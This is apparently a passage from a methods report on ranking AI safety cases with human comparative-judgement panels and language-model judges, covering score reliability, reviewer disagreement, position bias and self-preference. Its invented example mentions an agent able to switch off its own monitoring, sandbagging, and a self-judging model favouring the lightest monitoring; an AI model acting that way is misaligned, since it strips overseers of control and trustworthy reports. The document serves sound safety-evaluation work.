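Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes how this criticism reached the developers of the adaptive method. Their original software used four Swiss-style rounds and then looked for pairs about 0.67 log-odds apart, where the better piece of work wins about two times in three. The company that ran it later changed the algorithm. Hamilton and Tawn report that the change made the pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The known remedies require more comparisons, which use up some of the time adaptive pairing saves.

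A panel that chooses pairs adaptively should therefore not stop when the SSR reaches a target, because the SSR may get there too early. The two-group plan avoids this problem because it is fixed in advance.

### How sure the panel can be that A is best

A typical score difference in the two-group plan has a standard error of 0.68, so two cases are separated at the 95% level only if their scores differ by at least 1.33 (1.96 × 0.68). At that distance, reviewers would prefer the better case about 79% of the time. Only four of the 28 pairs are that far apart: A and D, A and H, C and H, and E and H. If all eight cases were equally good, an analyst who tested every pair would expect one or two such gaps by chance.

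The analyst can also estimate the chance that each case is truly the best. A computer draws many possible sets of true scores, consistent with the estimates and their errors, and counts how often each case comes first. The table assumes that the errors are independent and equally large, and that all true scores were equally plausible before the panel compared the cases. In the last column, one case counts as certainly better or worse than another only if their scores differ at the 95% level.

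| Case | Score | Chance of being truly best | Ranks not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 48% | 1–6 |
| C | 0.5 | 21% | 1–7 |
| E | 0.4 | 16% | 1–7 |
| F | 0.2 | 8% | 1–8 |
| G | 0.1 | 6% | 1–8 |
| B | −0.2 | 2% | 1–8 |
| D | −0.7 | Under 1% | 2–8 |
| H | −1.1 | Under 1% | 4–8 |

A is the best choice if the developer has to pick one case now, but there is a slightly better than even chance that another case is better. If the analyst expected the cases to be similar before seeing the judgements, A's chance of being the best would be lower still. A full ranking of all eight would suggest that the panel knows far more than it does. A more honest report would name a leading group of A, C and E, which has about an 85% chance of including the best case. The developer could then have a team examine all three in detail.

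### Circular preferences and unusual reviewers

A ranking can also fail because the reviewers' choices don't fit one scale. As a group, reviewers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each of them is consistent. Suppose three reviewers rank the cases, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Their rankings can differ like this if they give different weight to scope, argument and evidence.

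Loops also arise by chance. If three cases are equally good and reviewers judge each pair once, there is a one-in-four chance of a loop. If all eight cases were equal and the panel judged each of the 28 pairs once, it could expect 14 loops among the 56 possible trios. The two-group plan can't reveal loops of three, but it can reveal loops of four. A loop of narrow results means little, while a loop of 4–0 results suggests that a single ranking is misleading. A single result can also be a warning. Under the model, H has a 13% chance of beating A, so the probability of H winning four out of four is about 3 in 10,000.

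*Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement* (Gray, Rahat and colleagues, 2025) estimates the preference within each pair separately, without assuming a single scale, and then combines these estimates into a probability for every possible rank. Suppose three of four reviewers prefer E to F. If the analyst began by treating every level of support for E as equally likely, there is now an 81% chance that a majority of similar reviewers would prefer E. The paper also measures agreement within each pair, which helps identify the comparisons that divide the panel.

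The analyst can look for a reviewer who disagrees with the rest by comparing each reviewer's choices with a ranking based on the other seven. With the panel's scores, a typical reviewer should choose the higher-ranked case between five and six times in eight judgements. A given reviewer has about a 1% chance of doing so only twice, but the chance that at least one of the eight will do so by luck is about 9%.

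The analyst should therefore read the reviewer's written reasons before acting on the scores. They may show that the reviewer judged the layout, confused two files or misread the claim. In that case, the panel can correct the record or leave the judgements out, and should publish the ranking with and without the change. If the reasons are relevant and specific, the panel should keep the reviewer's judgements, because removing everyone who disagrees would raise the reliability without making the ranking more accurate.

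### A case that divides the panel

In the two-group plan, every reviewer judges G twice. Suppose five reviewers choose it both times and three reject it both times. G then has 10 wins out of 16, which is what its score of 0.1 predicts, so the total looks normal. But if every reviewer had about the same 64% chance of choosing G each time, the chance that all eight would judge it the same way both times would be less than 1%. Some reviewers probably find G strong and others find it unacceptable, rather than all of them finding it middling.

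Averaging these views may be fair for an essay, where judges can disagree about style and no fact would settle the matter. A safety argument is different because one broken step can defeat the conclusion, and a reviewer either has or has not noticed it. Suppose the three reviewers who reject G write that the agent can reach the account that controls its own monitoring and could switch the monitoring off. The other five didn't consider this. Their votes for G are evidence about the rest of the case, but not about whether the objection is right.

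Voting is a particularly poor way to find flaws that are hard to see. If each of eight reviewers independently has a 20% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice it, but only a 1% chance that a majority will. Someone on the panel usually has the necessary information, but averaging the votes discards it.

The panel should therefore deal with fatal objections before it publishes any scores. Reviewers are already instructed to report any gap that would alone be enough to reject a case. Once all the judgements are in, the organisers can collect these answers, remove the names and rewrite each one as a checkable statement with a page number. For G, one might be "The plan on page 14 lets the agent's account change the monitoring settings." The team that wrote G replies in writing, and reviewers with the right expertise check the reply against the shared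 evidence. Written exchanges come first because, in a meeting, three people may give way to five confident colleagues before anyone has checked the evidence.

The whole panel then discusses what remains in dispute. If the objection is wrong, G keeps its place, and the three reviewers can record whether they would now choose differently. If the objection is right, the developer rejects G or sends it back for repair, whatever its score. If the panel can't decide, the ranking should show G with the objection attached, and the developer should not deploy on the basis of G until someone has resolved the objection.

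An objection should not be an automatic veto. If each reviewer has even a 5% chance of wrongly seeing a fatal flaw in a sound case, a panel of eight will raise at least one false objection to about a third of sound cases. A veto would also let a reviewer who favours one case eliminate competing cases. Checking objections takes time, but far less than the 128 hours the panel has already spent reading.

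If the developer rejects G, the analyst should take it off the list of candidates but can keep its 16 judgements in the model. They still help place B, D, F and H, because each of those cases was compared with G four times. The analyst should also refit the scores without G's judgements. If the order of the other cases changes much, the reviewers' disagreement about G has affected the ranking of those cases too.

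## Adding language models as judges

The two-group plan takes the panel 128 hours of reading for 64 judgements. A language model can read all eight safety cases in minutes and judge each of the 28 pairs in both orders. It could reduce the panel's hours by judging the pairs that people skip, by picking out the close pairs that people should judge, or by checking each case for omissions before anyone compares it.

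### What each use requires

The two-group plan leaves out 12 pairs, such as A and C. If a model judged them as well as four fresh reviewers per pair, it would add the equivalent of 48 judgements, save 96 hours of reading and cut the typical standard error from 0.68 to 0.50. The model would have to choose the cases that the panel would choose, and its errors must not all be in the same direction. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts less often than they agreed with each other. Asking one model four times also doesn't produce four independent judgements, because it will probably repeat a misreading.

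The model first judges all 28 pairs to find the close ones, and the panel then reads those where the model's verdict is uncertain. If there are eight of these and four reviewers judge each, the panel needs 64 hours instead of 128. The model doesn't have to pick the right winner, but the pairs that are hard for it must also be hard for people. Because its verdicts don't count towards the scores, this selection doesn't inflate reliability as adaptive pairing does. The danger is that the model makes a confident mistake. For example, if it misses that G lets the agent switch off its own monitoring, G may look like an easy winner and get less human attention than it needs. The organisers should also keep some pairs that look one-sided, so that the panel compares strong cases with weak ones directly.

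An omission check requires the model to find a useful share of the real gaps without listing too many false ones. If it lists 20 supposed gaps per case and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing all eight cases takes eight hours. All the teams should get the same check and the same time to respond.

### Models reviewing assurance cases

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on omission checks. It had four models review four assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about security and reliability. One case was for a medical infusion pump and another was for a messaging server. The models checked whether a reader could follow each argument, whether its structure was sound, whether it was complete and clear, and whether it was convincing. With three kinds of prompt and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews.

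The infusion pump's safety case includes a claim that the developers have dealt with the risk of overinfusion, but no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 identified the claim, explained what was missing and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Prompts that split the task into steps made the reviews much more specific. On a scale from 1 (totally informative) to 5 (uninformative), average ratings ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 with these prompts and from 2.65 to 3.65 with a plain one.

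The models also made mistakes that would waste a team's time. They sometimes referred to nonexistent parts of a case, and they missed duplicate labels even though the prompt had told them to list every one. Their ratings of the cases hardly agreed, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from −0.16 to 0.15. A kappa of 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

Yu and colleagues had no list of the true faults, so they could not calculate what share of them the models found. One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews. The team concluded that people still need to refine what the models write. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because a claim with no support is visible on the page. It is harder to notice that a case never mentions sandbagging, or to doubt a premise, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did with the CrowdStrike outage.

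The organisers can make the task easier by writing the list of hazards themselves. The model then lists the page where each case covers each hazard, or marks the hazard as not found. A person can check those answers quickly, but the model won't add a hazard that the organisers forgot unless they also ask it for suggestions.

### How often order changes a model's verdict

Models that compare documents also show position effects. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models, now outdated, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one benchmark, each judge compared answers by 30 other models with those of a fixed opponent, in both orders. The judges chose the same answer both times in 57% to 82% of pairs. The direction of the effect varied, with GPT-4 leaning towards the second answer on this benchmark and towards the first on another. The length of the texts made little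 difference to the effect.

Verdicts changed most often when the two answers were close in quality, which supports using reversals to find close pairs. But this result is partly circular, because Shi and colleagues inferred quality from the judges' verdicts and counted each reversal as half a win for both sides, so reversals made two models look close. *What Proves You Wrong* avoided most of this problem by ranking its four models using only pairs whose verdicts did not change, and it found the same pattern.

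More recent judges vary even more. For *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists cast over 6,000 votes between pairs of AI-written research proposals. Fourteen models then judged the same pairs and matched the experts' overall preference 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random guessing. They did worst on feasibility, where only three models exceeded 60%. That is discouraging for a safety panel, which also has to judge whether a plan that sounds good would work.

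Eleven of the models judged 500 pairs again with the order swapped. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Match with experts, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88.1% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 83.8% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 61.7% |

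GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, was the least consistent and the least accurate, but among the other models consistency did not predict accuracy well. DeepSeek V3.2 changed almost three in ten verdicts and still matched the experts about as often as Qwen3-Max. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate judge in the main test, was missing from the swap because its original access point had gone offline. A safety panel may also be unable to repeat a test later, so it should save every output and record the exact model version.

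A 70% match is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues report two measures of expert agreement that are difficult to reconcile. The first is that two experts agreed on 56.8% of overall choices. By the calculation used earlier for GDPval, a judge that always picked the generally favoured proposal would then match a single expert about 68% of the time, so the better models would already be near the ceiling. The second is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. For two equally common choices, that normally means about 80% agreement, which would put the ceiling near 89% and the models well below it.

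A model can also change its verdict for no visible reason. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that pair. The order varied at random between repeats, so position may explain some of this. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. Larger models are probably more consistent, as the strongest ones tested by Shi and colleagues repeated their verdicts at least 95% of the time when the prompt and order stayed the same. Repeats are cheap to run. Six runs in each order for all 28 pairs make 336 comparisons, and the organisers can add a second wording of the prompt.

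### Swapping the order shrinks the differences

Showing a model each pair in both orders stops position from favouring one document, but it also pulls the overall result towards 50%, because a model that chooses by position gives each document one win. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a study by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, the model chose by position on a median of 40% of items (range 8% to 84%), taking the first text both times or the second text both times.

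Suppose a language model judge decides 40% of comparisons by position and chooses the stronger case in 80% of the rest. If each pair is shown in both orders, the stronger case wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. Its lead on the log-odds scale falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the judge's scores will be much closer together than they would be without the position bias.

Position bias is often stronger for some items than for others, which can change a ranking that an equal bias would leave unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the items by position when it judged its own product descriptions, but only 26% when it judged those by other models. Its own descriptions won 63% of all comparisons, but 83% of those it did not decide by position. An analyst should therefore report how many pairs the model decided by position for each safety case, and should not combine the model's verdicts with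 the panel's as if they were on the same scale.

### Weighting judges by consistency

When several models act as judges, the analyst can estimate how far to trust each one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model called BT-sigma, in which judge k has its own number, σ_k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j) / σ_k))

The σ works like the separate factor for each reviewer described earlier, but it divides the score difference instead of multiplying it, so a larger σ means a less dependable judge.

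BT-sigma uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer, not just its choice. It first averages the probabilities from the two presentation orders. If a model gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when B comes first, the average is 55%. Without using human labels, it then adjusts the scores and every judge's σ together until the predicted probabilities fit the observed ones as well as possible. A judge whose preferences often form loops gets a large σ and has less influence.

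The paper tested this with eight small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), which compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.505 for BT-sigma, 0.494 for the unweighted Bradley–Terry model and 0.452 for simple averaging. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the main benefit of BT-sigma was not having to know in advance which judge was best.

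BT-sigma uses probabilities that many commercial models do not provide, although the share of wins over repeated runs might serve as a rough substitute. It also does not correct a bias that a judge applies consistently. A judge that always chose the longer safety case would never produce a loop and would give the same verdict in both orders, so BT-sigma would rate it as highly reliable. The concern is realistic because the models in *Ideation Arena* chose the longer of two proposals from similarly strong systems 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the experts.

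For the same reason, the analyst should not put people and models into one BT-sigma fit. If reviewers disagreed because only some of them noticed a fatal gap, they would look noisy, and a model that consistently missed the gap could outweigh them.

### Models judging their own work

A developer that wants a quick check will probably use its own model. In the invented example, that model may also run the coding agent that the eight cases describe, and some teams may have used it to draft their cases.

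Language models seem to favor text written by language models. The five model judges tested by Laurito and colleagues chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If the panel's model shares this preference, a team can gain an advantage with it just by having AI write the safety case.

It is less clear whether models favour their own text in particular. Żatuchin compared how often each model chose its own descriptions with how often the other models chose them. After allowing for general differences between writers and between judges, models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than the other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study could easily have missed an effect of three points or less, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs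 a company whose business depends partly on the answer, but the underlying counts are public.

Other results he summarises are mixed. In a study where 20 judges compared pairs of outputs of equal quality, eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. Two studies found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Another concluded that when strong judges prefer their own answers on checkable questions, the preference is mostly justified because those answers are correct.

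These experiments vary who wrote a text but do not vary whom it is about. No published test seems to have asked a model to judge safety documents about itself or its developer. The closest result in Żatuchin's summary is that judges scored an answer differently when it was labelled as their own, whoever had written it.

Pairing would cancel part of a model's bias towards its own deployment, because all eight cases argue for deploying the same agent. But the cases propose different restrictions, and a biased model might favour the one with the lightest monitoring. None of the bias would cancel in an omission check. Using the agent as a judge is also circular when a case has to show that the agent isn't hiding its abilities, so its verdict on that case is worth very little.

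The organisers should therefore use models from at least two other developers and ask each team how much of its case a model wrote. If the documents are too sensitive to send to a competitor, the organisers can run an open-weight model on the company's own computers. Under either option, the models will still share a tendency to favour model-written text, so the organisers should check whether the models rate the AI-drafted cases higher than the reviewers do.

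### Testing a model against the panel

Before a model influences the ranking, the organisers can have it judge, in both orders, the 16 pairs that the panel has already judged. It should get the same instruction and evidence folder as the reviewers. The organisers should choose the model version, the wording and the pass mark before they see any results. A pair counts as a match only if the model picks the panel's winner in both orders.

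With the panel's scores, about 12 of the 16 pairs would have a clear majority, and the other four would split two to two. A model that picked winners at random, but kept the same picks when the order of each pair was reversed, would have a 7% chance of matching at least nine of the 12 majorities and a 2% chance of matching at least ten. Ten is therefore a sensible pass mark. Even a model that always chose the truly better case would match only about ten, because a majority of the four reviewers sometimes prefers the weaker one.

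Ten matches out of 12 would show that the model does better than chance, but its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 52% to 98%. Even 12 out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate of 74%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share cases.

If the model passes, the organisers would be justified in having it judge the 12 skipped pairs and publishing a second ranking that includes them, next to the panel's own. They should expect less agreement on those pairs, because models are less dependable when two documents are close. In the example, the cases in the skipped pairs are 0.55 log-odds apart on average, compared with 0.91 for the pairs that people judged. The organisers could also use the model to choose pairs for any further round of reading.

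Agreement with the panel would not justify replacing the reviewers, or using the model on safety cases for another system without a new test. It also would not show that the model can find fatal flaws. If case A is both the strongest and the best presented, a model that responds only to presentation will agree with the panel about A. If the model contradicts a 4–0 vote, someone should read its reasons before dismissing them, because they may include something that all four reviewers missed.

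Planted faults are a better test of whether the model follows the argument. The organisers can copy sections of older safety cases, then remove the evidence for a claim or break a step in the reasoning, while keeping the length and layout the same. The model compares each original with its damaged copy in both orders. Since the organisers know the right answer, they can run 40 such pairs without using the panel's reading time. If the model chooses the original in 36 of them, its true success rate on faults of that kind is probably between 76% and 97%. The organisers can also use the damaged copies to test the omission check, by counting how many planted gaps the model lists and how many nonexistent gaps it lists.
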